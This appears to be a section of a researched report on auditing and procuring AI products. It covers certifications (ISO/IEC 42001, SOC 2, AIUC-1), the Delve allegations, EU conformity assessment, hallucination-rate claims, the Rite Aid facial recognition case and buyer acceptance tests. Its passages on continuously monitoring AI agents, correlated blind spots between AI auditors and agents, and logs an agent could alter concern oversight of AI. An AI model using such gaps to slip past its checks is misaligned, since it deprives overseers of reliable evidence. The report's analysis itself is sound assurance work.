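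These checks are harder for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. An agent's weights can stay the same while its memory, tools or data change its behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for continuous monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports, to check that the agent still has the properties its testers validated. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) identifies three kinds of change to watch: changes to the agent's memory and the information it retrieves, new versions of its tools, and changes in its surroundings or workload. The paper considers how to decide which changes should trigger a new validation or a return to an earlier version an unsolved problem.

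Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, reviewed 13 frameworks for AI audits and found that they rely on documents and lack the automation that continuous checks require. They propose breaking each claim into small tests that software can repeat, so that a failed test automatically casts doubt on the claim it supports. They demonstrated this by applying Australia's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot. They rated their framework ready for continuous use, using a benchmark they designed themselves.

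*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) notes that frequent checks detect problems sooner but add expense, delays and unnecessary alerts, so it recommends stricter checks for agents that do legal, financial or customer-facing work. If another AI agent performs the checks, it can drift in the same way as the agents it examines. Records are also often inadequate. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) finds that controls that block an agent's dangerous actions may not record who approved an action or which policy applied at the time.

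### What vendors offer today

Providers commonly let customers select a fixed version of a model, but customers have to trust the provider not to change it. Amazon and Google rent out secure hardware, and Nvidia's recent graphics processors include it. Schnabl and colleagues compare their published enclave software to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose software outsiders can also inspect. The parts of an attested audit therefore exist, but no leading AI developer appears to sell a service that signs each answer and links it to an independent safety audit. Buyers can run output tests without the provider's help, so these tests are the most practical check on a remote service for now.

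## Certificates that vendors show to buyers

Most buyers can't test an AI product as thoroughly as an auditor could, so many ask the vendor for a certificate instead. These certificates usually cover the vendor's procedures or data security, and only some involve testing the AI product itself.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and checks that an organisation uses to run its AI. It covers how the organisation manages AI, not the safety of any individual model. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. According to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, the standard has an annex of 38 controls, and each organisation records those it selects in a Statement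 of Applicability.

The vendor of the X-ray software described earlier could earn this certificate by showing that it assesses the risk of missed collapsed lungs, sets a target for sensitivity, tests each version against the target and acts on failures. But the vendor chooses the target, so it could set 80%, document its reasons and still conform. A hospital that needs 95% could not learn from the certificate that the target was lower.

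A certification audit usually has four steps:

1. The vendor and the certifier agree on the scope, which is the list of sites, activities and AI systems that the certificate will cover.
2. Auditors review documents, such as the risk assessments and the Statement of Applicability, to see whether the management system is complete on paper.
3. Auditors interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures.
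4. If the vendor conforms, the certifier issues the certificate. It then makes surveillance visits, normally once a year, until the next full audit after three years.

DQS, a certification body, treats the document review and the main audit as two stages of one independent audit. The whole process typically takes 12 to 16 weeks, according to abscerts, a small certifier. Buyers can easily overlook a certificate's scope. A company could hold a valid certificate for one division while selling a product from another.

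As in audits of frontier developers, a sample can miss problems. If a vendor never assessed the risks of four of its 40 AI systems, an auditor who picks six at random has a 51% chance of missing all four. Auditors also sample records rather than the product's answers, so they can confirm that the vendor tested version 4 of a product without repeating the test.

Accreditation bodies, most of them national, assess certifiers against a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, so that they can demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. Certifiers must also avoid judging their own work. DQS does not design or implement its clients' management systems, and ERM CVS offers internal audits only to companies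 it does not certify (*ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*). These rules still let the vendor choose and pay its certifier. They also don't bind unaccredited certifiers, so a buyer needs to know who accredited the certifier named on the certificate.

### SOC 2 reports and the AIUC-1 standard

SOC 2 is the most common security check on American technology companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote its criteria, and an accounting firm examines whether a vendor's controls, such as restrictions on who can open customers' files, meet them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. The result is technically an auditor's opinion, not a certificate. A buyer can learn more from a Type 2 report than from an ISO certificate, because the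 report describes the auditor's tests and their results. But those tests concern information systems, so they wouldn't show whether a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice.

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, does require tests of the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, wrote it, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that more than 100 security executives contributed. The audit covers a named product or agent, according to the audit firm Sensiba. According to Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps, then tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, leaked data and unsafe use of tools, and an auditor reviews the evidence. *axigetik*, a listing by the reseller Cabahu, reports that the standard has 51 requirements, with technical tests at least every quarter.

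| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC, with advice from security executives |
| What it covers | An organisation's management of AI | Controls over information systems | A named AI product or agent |
| Who checks | A certification body | An accounting firm | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor reviews the evidence |
| How often | Full audit every three years, with visits in between | Usually every year | Controls every year, technical tests at least every quarter |
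| What buyers can see | The certificate and its scope | The auditor's report, usually under a non-disclosure agreement | The certificate and, if the vendor shares it, the audit report |

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, tested its voice agents against more than 5,000 simulated attacks to earn the certificate. If an agent passed 5,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate for attacks of that kind would be below 0.06% by the rule of three. If the attacks instead came from templates, with 25 attacks per template and a correlation of 0.1 as in Kaur's example, they would count as about 1,470 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise to 0.2%. A buyer would therefore need to know how many trials failed and how AIUC generated the attacks, as well as the total number of trials.

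The certificate also makes a vendor eligible for insurance against harm caused by its agents. AIUC compares itself to the car insurers that developed crash tests. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies should test agents, just as Toyota does not run the crash tests on its own cars. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, another co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, and an auditor from Schellman argue that insurance gives the tester a stake in the result. An insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary certifier collects its fee either way. The insurer would also learn from claims which certified agents failed in use, and could improve the tests.

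The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. The insurance is provided through Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share risks, so other firms may pay much of any claim. AIUC, meanwhile, earns money from each new certificate and policy. It also writes the standard, helps vendors meet it, runs the tests and issues the certificates, roles that an accredited ISO certifier could not combine for one client. Insurance gives no incentive to prevent harms that never lead to a claim, such as poor advice that a customer does not recognise as poor.

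### The allegations against Delve

The value of any of these documents depends on whether the auditor did the work. Delve is a start-up that prepares companies for SOC 2 and other audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of its customers alleged that Delve faked much of this work by writing auditors' conclusions in advance and supplying invented evidence (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve denies this. *The Delve Scandal* (Sherry) reports the company's first reply and the reactions of several customers, and its chief executive gave a longer answer in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* (Kaushik).

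| Allegation | Delve's answer | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of audit reports were nearly identical | Companies use standard controls, so reports overlap | Delve confirmed that reports had leaked but said they were valid |
| Customers received invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings | Templates were only starting points, and customers had to finalise them | One customer, Wispr Flow, found gaps between its policies and its practice |
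| Audit firms signed reports without real checks | The firms were independent and accredited | Delve later said it was removing firms that did not meet its standards |

Kaushik says the posts came from an attacker who bought the product under false pretences and stole company data, and that the posts mix fabricated claims with selected screenshots. Kaushik also concedes that Delve grew quickly and fell short of its own standard. Delve offered customers free new audits and halted all automation that interacts with audits. These steps suggest that something had gone wrong, but they are not an admission of fraud.

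Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Neither Sherry nor The Tech reported a finding against Delve by a court or regulator, so the accusation of fraud should not be treated as proved. The figure of 493 nearly identical reports, which Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* repeats, is also an allegation.

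The AICPA has confirmed a more general problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes an AICPA official who says that some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms. If a firm gives clients identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, its audits do not meet professional standards. Other accountants review firms in the AICPA's programme every three years. In May 2026, the AICPA told these reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, they may need to compare several files, often about five.

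A buyer who sees only one vendor's report can't tell whether another vendor received the same one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may be liable themselves.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

SOC 2, AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone doesn't meet this requirement. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses on an organisation's practices, while the Act focuses on individual AI systems and product safety.

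The provider can often do the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
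| Biometric systems, such as remote identification of people | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied recognised European standards, otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that postponed the dates originally set in the Act (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*). Until the new dates, buyers in Europe will mostly have to rely on voluntary checks.

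The EU requires less independence in assessing hiring software than New York City does, where an outside auditor must calculate the impact ratios. But the EU's assessment covers more than bias. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. The Act sets no general minimum for accuracy, so a mediocre system could pass. Still, buyers and regulators can test the stated figure, as the researchers at Michigan did with the one in Epic's information sheet.

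### Grading the independence of an audit

Professional rules usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, first published in September 2026, replaces this distinction with three grades from 0 to 3. It is meant for audits of AI agents, including those in which another AI agent does some of the checking.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
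|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and safeguards | The agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The company that runs the agent or hosts its records |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the vendor pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents a record before committing to it |
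| 3 | A party other than the vendor, which appoints and pays the auditor | No AI components | Only someone who can break the secure hardware |

The middle column matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If an agent and an AI auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If a vendor's AI model and an auditor's model each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, both miss the same 10%, so the auditor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which both models would miss about 5% of faults. Using a model from another company therefore helps, but much less than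 a buyer might expect. The study tested AI models judging text, so the correlation in real audits may differ.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that one weakness is enough to spoil an audit. Even a regulator's auditor would get 0 if they used the vendor's own model and relied on the agent's account of its actions.

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that checks invoices, and shows buyers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes the agent. The protocol would probably grade the audit as follows:

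- Control of the auditor gets a 2, because the certifier is a separate organisation that the vendor pays.
- Shared components get a 3 if people did the checking themselves. If the certifier used an AI tool and nobody disclosed which model it ran on, the protocol would allow at most a 1.
- Evidence gets a 1 at best, because the auditors relied on logs and documents that the vendor could have edited before they arrived.

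The overall grade is 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest at least a 2 in each column for high-risk systems, so this audit would fall short. Hiring a more independent certifier would not raise the grade, because the evidence would still be weak. Tamper-evident logs, like those described for deployed models, could raise it to 2. ISO/IEC 42006 would not require these logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that it addresses the auditor's impartiality but neither of the other two columns.

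The grades themselves need testing. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit using an agent from the same model family would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. But they assumed the inputs to this calculation rather than measuring them, and other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Their model also leaves out false alarms and faults that human auditors find on their own.

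The lowest grade can also mislead. In the same model, an in-house team with excellent evidence and no shared AI components has an overall grade of 1 but detects at least 51.6% of each type of fault. It outperforms an audit graded 2 in every column, which detects as little as 45.8%. The three grades together are therefore more informative. Some grades are also debatable. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3 for control of the auditor, but providers generally choose and pay these bodies, which fits Ghanem and Al-Bander's description of a 2.

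A high grade also does not show that the auditor asked the right question. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance". Even if the invoice agent's audit earned a 3 in every column, a buyer could not learn from the certificate how many false invoices the agent lets through.

### The case for certifying management systems

Many failures come from the way a company works, and testing its model can't prevent them. A rule that two people must approve every change might have kept xAI's chatbot Grok from running with altered instructions in 2025. A certification auditor can check whether such a rule exists and whether staff follow it. This check, like an audit of a frontier developer's procedures, can stay useful when the product changes. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes the certificate as a way to build confidence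 in how a company manages its AI.

One certification audit can serve all of a vendor's customers, including a small school district that could never send its own auditors. Certification can also make better measurement possible by requiring the vendor to set targets and keep test records. The vendor can give those records to buyers who ask, and without them it may not know how often its product fails.

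The benefits of certification depend on vendors setting good targets and keeping honest records. A company can follow a careful procedure and still accept a failure rate that its customers would not. Certification is probably most useful for finding vendors with no working procedures, and less useful for choosing between two that have them. Comparing the failure rates of certified and uncertified vendors would help show whether the certificate predicts safer products, but a lower rate among certified vendors might only mean that careful companies are more likely to apply.

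## Buying AI without specialist staff

A buyer that wants more than a certificate has to test the product or get checkable promises from the vendor. Few school districts, small hospitals or small companies employ anyone to do this. Some of the most useful checks need only a clear definition, a few dozen cases and a spreadsheet, but several obstacles keep buyers from running even those.

### What stops buyers from checking

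The seller usually knows more about the product than the buyer does. The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars. Suppose half the vendors of an AI tool sell a version worth $100,000 to a hospital, half sell a version worth $40,000, and hospitals can't tell them apart. A hospital will then pay at most the average, $70,000. If the better tool costs $80,000 to build and support, its vendor loses money on every sale and leaves the market. A vendor that spends money on safety has the same problem if buyers can't see the result.

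Guarantees and brand names can help buyers when the seller knows how good the product is, but AI vendors don't always know how well their products will work for a new customer. The right alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model varied widely between health systems, so even an honest vendor could not have told a new hospital which threshold it would need.

Vendors also quote figures without defining them. Epic's information sheet, for example, gave an AUROC without making clear which definition of sepsis Epic had used. To check such a figure, a buyer needs cases with known answers and someone who can work out how many cases are needed. *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), reports that many organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones, struggle even to navigate the standards and frameworks for AI.

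Confidentiality terms can stop one buyer from sharing test results with another. Evolv shares one of its test reports only under a non-disclosure agreement. Some software licences contain DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish benchmark results. General bans on reverse engineering or automated queries can also prevent a proper test, even if the vendor wrote them for other reasons.

Many buyers get AI as part of a product whose seller doesn't control the model. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The company uses another firm's AI model under a click-through agreement it can't negotiate, so it can promise its customer little beyond what the agreement covers. AI agents involve even more parties. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for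 them as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can ensure an agent's reliability alone.

Replacing an installed product is expensive. Utica kept its weapons scanners in 12 schools because it could not afford to replace them. A buyer therefore has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

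Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had said it produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement an AI system presents as fact. The two limits are equal, so a buyer would first need to know how a critical error differs from a severe one.

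In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces over these figures, which he called "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. No court decided whether the figures were true. Pieces paid nothing, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

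A hospital could have asked Pieces four questions without any technical knowledge:

- What makes an error severe? A wrong dose surely counts, but a wrong date for an old operation might not.
- Is the rate a share of summaries, sentences or individual facts?
- Did Pieces count errors before or after hospital staff had corrected the drafts?
- Who looked for the errors, and how many did they overlook?

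The answer to the second question alone can change the result twentyfold. A rate of one in 100,000 means up to 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries if it is measured per summary, but up to 1,080 if it is measured per sentence and each summary has 20 sentences.

The claim also needs a great deal of evidence. By the rule of three, the number of outputs that someone must check without finding a severe error is:

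3 / (1/100,000) = 300,000

Checking the required 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had produced 18 times that many summaries, so what matters is how many of them anyone checked. If the reviewers overlooked half of all severe errors, they would have had to check 600,000.

A hospital couldn't confirm such a claim by itself, but it could refute one with fairly little work. Suppose its doctors check 1,000 summaries, which takes about 83 hours, and find one severe error. If the advertised rate were true, they would have had at most a 1% chance of finding any. The hospital would need to define "severe" in writing before it started, or the vendor could say the error doesn't count.

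The settlement is mainly about definitions. Pieces must clearly disclose in its advertising what its metrics mean, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have a third-party auditor substantiate its claims. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end it after one. A definition makes a claim testable, but a buyer should also ask how many outputs were checked and how many errors were found.

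### A buyer held responsible for not testing

Texas acted against a seller, but in December 2023 the FTC sued a buyer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had bought facial recognition systems from two vendors (FTC, 2023). The systems compared shoppers' faces with a database of people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing, and sent an alert to employees' phones when they found a match. Most entries in the database included instructions for employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

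The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested either system's accuracy or asked the vendors for test results. In its contract, the first vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of its facial recognition. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

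Anyone with a list of alert times and places could have found many of the errors without looking at any faces. In May 2020, employees at a store in the Bronx added a person's picture to the database. By July, the system had raised over 1,000 alerts for this person, more than 99% in or near Los Angeles. Across all stores, over 2,000 alerts between December 2019 and July 2020 matched a person whom other alerts had placed too far away, too recently, to have made the journey.

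Store employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Employees at another store called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and so were more likely to be wrong.

Rite Aid could have learned much of this by keeping a modest record of the pilot. If employees had followed up 100 randomly chosen alerts and found 60 of them wrong, Rite Aid could have concluded that between 50% and 69% of all alerts were wrong, using the same interval method as for the weapons scanner earlier. The second system had a button for reporting a "Bad Match", but employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. The remaining third would be a poor sample because employees may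 have been more likely to record some outcomes than others.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations about its use of facial recognition but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) treats the case as a sign of what can happen to businesses that ignore the FTC's guidelines on biometric data. Because Rite Aid settled, no court ruled on how much testing a buyer must do. The case also concerned harm to consumers, so it does not establish a duty to test every AI product. But the vendors' disclaimers did not protect Rite Aid, so a buyer that signs a similar contract should assume it will have to measure the system's errors itself.

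### What governments offer buyers

The US government is a large buyer of AI and has rules for its own purchases. Memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, directs federal agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, according to the OECD's summary. It also requires contracts to prohibit vendors from training publicly available AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

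A second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers large language models. It requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. These requests are meant to show that a model is truthful and politically neutral, so they leave out much of what a hospital or school would call safety. The memorandum doesn't require an independent test, and it advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. When an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn depends on whether the developer cooperates.

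The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has gone further with a new contract clause for language models, which took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of a model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report any material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the answers worse. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause overrides conflicting terms in click-through agreements, which removes one of the obstacles described above.

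The seven-day rule covers only changes that make the product materially worse, and it relies on the contractor to notice them, so a contractor that doesn't test new versions may have nothing to report. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), an earlier draft also required 30 days' notice before any planned material change, including replacing a model. Such a rule is easier to enforce, because a buyer can more easily establish that a vendor replaced a model than that the new model is worse.

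The UK has relied on plans and guidance. In September 2025, the government published a roadmap for a credible market in third-party AI assurance, which Whittaker summarises in *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*. The roadmap could eventually give small buyers someone to hire, but it is a policy paper and places no duty on vendors.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on September 8, 2026, is for public bodies that build or buy AI. A team works through lists of questions, such as how it will ensure that a supplier's software is robust and what it will do if that software fails. It then scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. The toolkit also suggests remedies, including setting clear limits for acceptable performance, having a procedure for switching the system off, and getting independent experts to attack the system.

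The questions are useful, and a team without specialists could answer many of them. The scores are much less reliable. An unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as an almost certain but trivial problem (5 × 1). The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 5%, without specifying a period or a number of uses. If software makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 answers, the likelihood score is 1 for a single answer, but it should be 5 for a department that receives 10,000 answers a year. The toolkit's listed ways to transfer risk also include warning users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk. Rite Aid's first vendor put much the same warning on its alerts, but the warning did not make them more accurate.

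| | What vendors must do | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum on language models | Supply documents and a way to report bad outputs | The agency reads what the vendor supplies | Binding on agencies, lapses in December 2027 unless extended |
| GSA clause | Report harmful changes and violations, and accept government tests | The government may test but doesn't have to | In force, with formal rulemaking to follow |
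| UK assurance roadmap | Nothing | Outside assessors, once the market develops | Policy plan |
| UK risk toolkit | Nothing directly | The public body assesses itself | Guidance |

There seems to be no published evidence yet that any of these measures has led to safer purchases. The Department of Energy (2026) wrote the language-model memorandum into its purchasing policy in May, which shows that agencies are adopting the rules but not that the rules work. The GSA clause and the UK toolkit are only a few months old. A government could test a rule by comparing how often purchased systems fail before and after it takes effect, but only if it recorded failures in both periods.

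### An acceptance test with 59 cases

A buyer can run a small test before accepting a product. Suppose a town council wants software that flags urgent messages from residents, such as reports of a gas leak. The council wants to be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 5% of urgent messages. As with the X-ray software, this requires testing it on 59 representative urgent messages without a miss.

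1. The council and the vendor agree in writing what counts as an urgent message and what counts as a miss.
2. Two employees go through a random selection of last year's messages until they have found 59 urgent ones. They discuss any disagreements instead of dropping those messages, because the disputed ones are probably the hardest.
3. The vendor sets up the software as residents will use it, without seeing the test messages.
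4. An employee runs the 59 messages once. A single miss means the software has failed.
5. The employee also runs 300 ordinary messages and counts the false alarms, because software that flagged everything would pass the first part.

The council can use the last step to estimate how much work the software will create. If the software flags 30 of the 300 ordinary messages and the council receives 200 messages a day, staff can expect about 20 false alarms a day.

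A vendor could fairly object that the test rejects many good products. Software that misses only 1% of urgent messages has a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. A larger test can allow a few misses and still give the council the same 95% confidence:

| Urgent messages | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the software misses 1% | Chance of passing if it misses 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
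| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% |

If the council can find 124 urgent messages, the larger test is worth the extra work because it is less likely to reject a good product. The council must choose the size in advance, because starting with 59 and adding more only after a miss gives an inadequate product a second chance to pass.

Retakes cause a similar problem. Software with a true miss rate of 5% would have about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests, even if each used new messages. If the vendor fixes the software and repeats the test on the old messages, a pass proves little, because the vendor may have fixed only those cases. A contract could allow one retake with new messages and a larger sample.

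The 59 messages also have to resemble the ones the council will receive. If 20 of them report the same gas leak, those 20 provide little more evidence than one would. If only five are in Spanish, the system could catch all five and still miss up to 45% of Spanish messages in use. A council with many Spanish-speaking residents should test messages in Spanish separately.

### Contract terms that make claims checkable

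A test before purchase covers one version on one day, so the buyer needs rights in the contract to keep checking. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of the GSA clause, which combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests by the buyer. A buyer who gets only a notice learns that the old model is going away, but not whether the new one is good enough. Zava also warns private buyers not to assume that they have the GSA's bargaining power.

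| Term | Main cost to the buyer | Likely objection from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Defined metrics, with thresholds | Staff must decide which errors matter | Results depend on the customer's data and staff |
| Silent trial on local data | Weeks or months of delay, and work to find the right answers | Delayed payment, and access to private data |
| Notice of new versions, with time to test them | A new test for each important change | Security fixes can't wait, and old versions are expensive to run |
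| Logs of inputs, outputs, versions and outcomes | Storage, privacy safeguards and staff time | Logs may reveal trade secrets |
| Incident reports, including from other customers | Someone must read and act on them | Reports may encourage lawsuits or help attackers |
| Right to leave if the product fails | Moving data and retraining staff | Uncertain income |

In a silent trial, the software runs on real cases but staff don't see its output, as with the sepsis scores at the Tufts hospitals. A silent trial can reveal faults that a test on old records would miss, such as a connection that delivers laboratory results too late, but it may take a long time. If the council receives four urgent messages a week, it will need 15 weeks to collect 59. A sensible compromise is to test the software on old messages before signing the contract and run the silent trial in the contract's first months, with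 full payment due only after the software passes.

The objection to defined metrics has some merit, since a vendor can't control how a hospital keeps its records. The parties can therefore agree on the operating conditions under which a metric applies, as in the measurable claim about the X-ray software. If a vendor advertises a figure but refuses to put it in the contract under any conditions, the buyer has some reason to doubt it.

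Vendors may also object to secret tests. Under the GSA's June draft, the government could withhold its test questions and methods unless it used the results against the contractor. A vendor needs to know what counts as a failure to prepare fairly, but it could train its software on any questions it has seen. The buyer can resolve this by disclosing the definitions, the threshold and a few sample questions while keeping the rest secret.

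A small buyer could ask for 30 days' notice of planned version changes, access to the new version during that time, and the right to stay on the old version until the buyer's test is complete. The notice period needs an exception for emergencies, such as the one in the June draft, which required notice of unplanned changes and security problems as soon as practicable. A seller that depends on another company's model may be unable to promise these terms, but it can promise to pass on every notice it receives and to repeat the buyer's test at regular intervals.

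Logs are useful only if someone records what happened after each output. Rite Aid's first system had no way to record this, and employees mostly ignored the feature for doing so in the second. A small buyer may find it more realistic to follow up 20 randomly chosen alerts a month than to require a record for every alert. After a year it would have 240 outcomes, enough to estimate the share of false alarms to within about six percentage points.

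Vendors have also resisted terms about responsibility and exit. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The GSA accepted part of this, and its final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause also caps what the contractor owes for removing its system at 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the contractor would pay at most $100,000, and the government would cover any removal costs above that. A cap makes the risk easier for a vendor to accept and price, but a buyer should estimate what leaving would cost before agreeing to one.

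A small buyer is unlikely to get all these terms. Defined metrics, permission to test and the right to end the contract after a failed test are probably the most valuable, because together they let the buyer act on what it finds. Logs and notices help mainly if the buyer has time to use them.

### Pooled testing for small buyers

Small buyers can share the work of testing. A hospital that sees only six confirmed cases of collapsed lung in a few months can't test X-ray software on its own, because even if the software caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. Ten such hospitals would have 60 cases, enough for the 59-case test. If the design and analysis take 200 hours, each hospital would contribute 20 hours.

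As with the pooled hiring audits in New York City, the average can hide a bad result at one site. If the software misses 30% of cases at one hospital because its X-ray machine is old, and none at the other nine, the average miss rate is 3%, which is within the 5% limit. The hospitals should therefore record results by site and type of machine, and a site with unusual equipment should collect more cases of its own.

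Pooling works best for facts that are the same for every buyer. If one school district finds that a scanner misses a certain knife at a certain sensitivity setting, the finding should hold for other districts with the same scanner, software version and setting. The share of false alarms depends on what pupils carry, so each district has to measure that itself.

Someone also has to organise and pay for the test. Each buyer would prefer to wait for another to do it, since a shared result is as useful to those who didn't contribute. A purchasing group could solve this by adding a small fee to each order. If 40 districts paid $500 each, they would raise $20,000, about what Evolv reportedly paid for the test in Columbus. The districts, rather than the vendor, would then choose the knives and own the report.

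Governments already share some purchasing material. M-25-22 directed the GSA to set up a repository of best practices, and the UK toolkit encourages departments to send their lists of AI risks to a central team. Shared test results would help small buyers more than shared risk lists, because a buyer could compare products before choosing one. For buyers to share results, each contract would need a clause permitting it.
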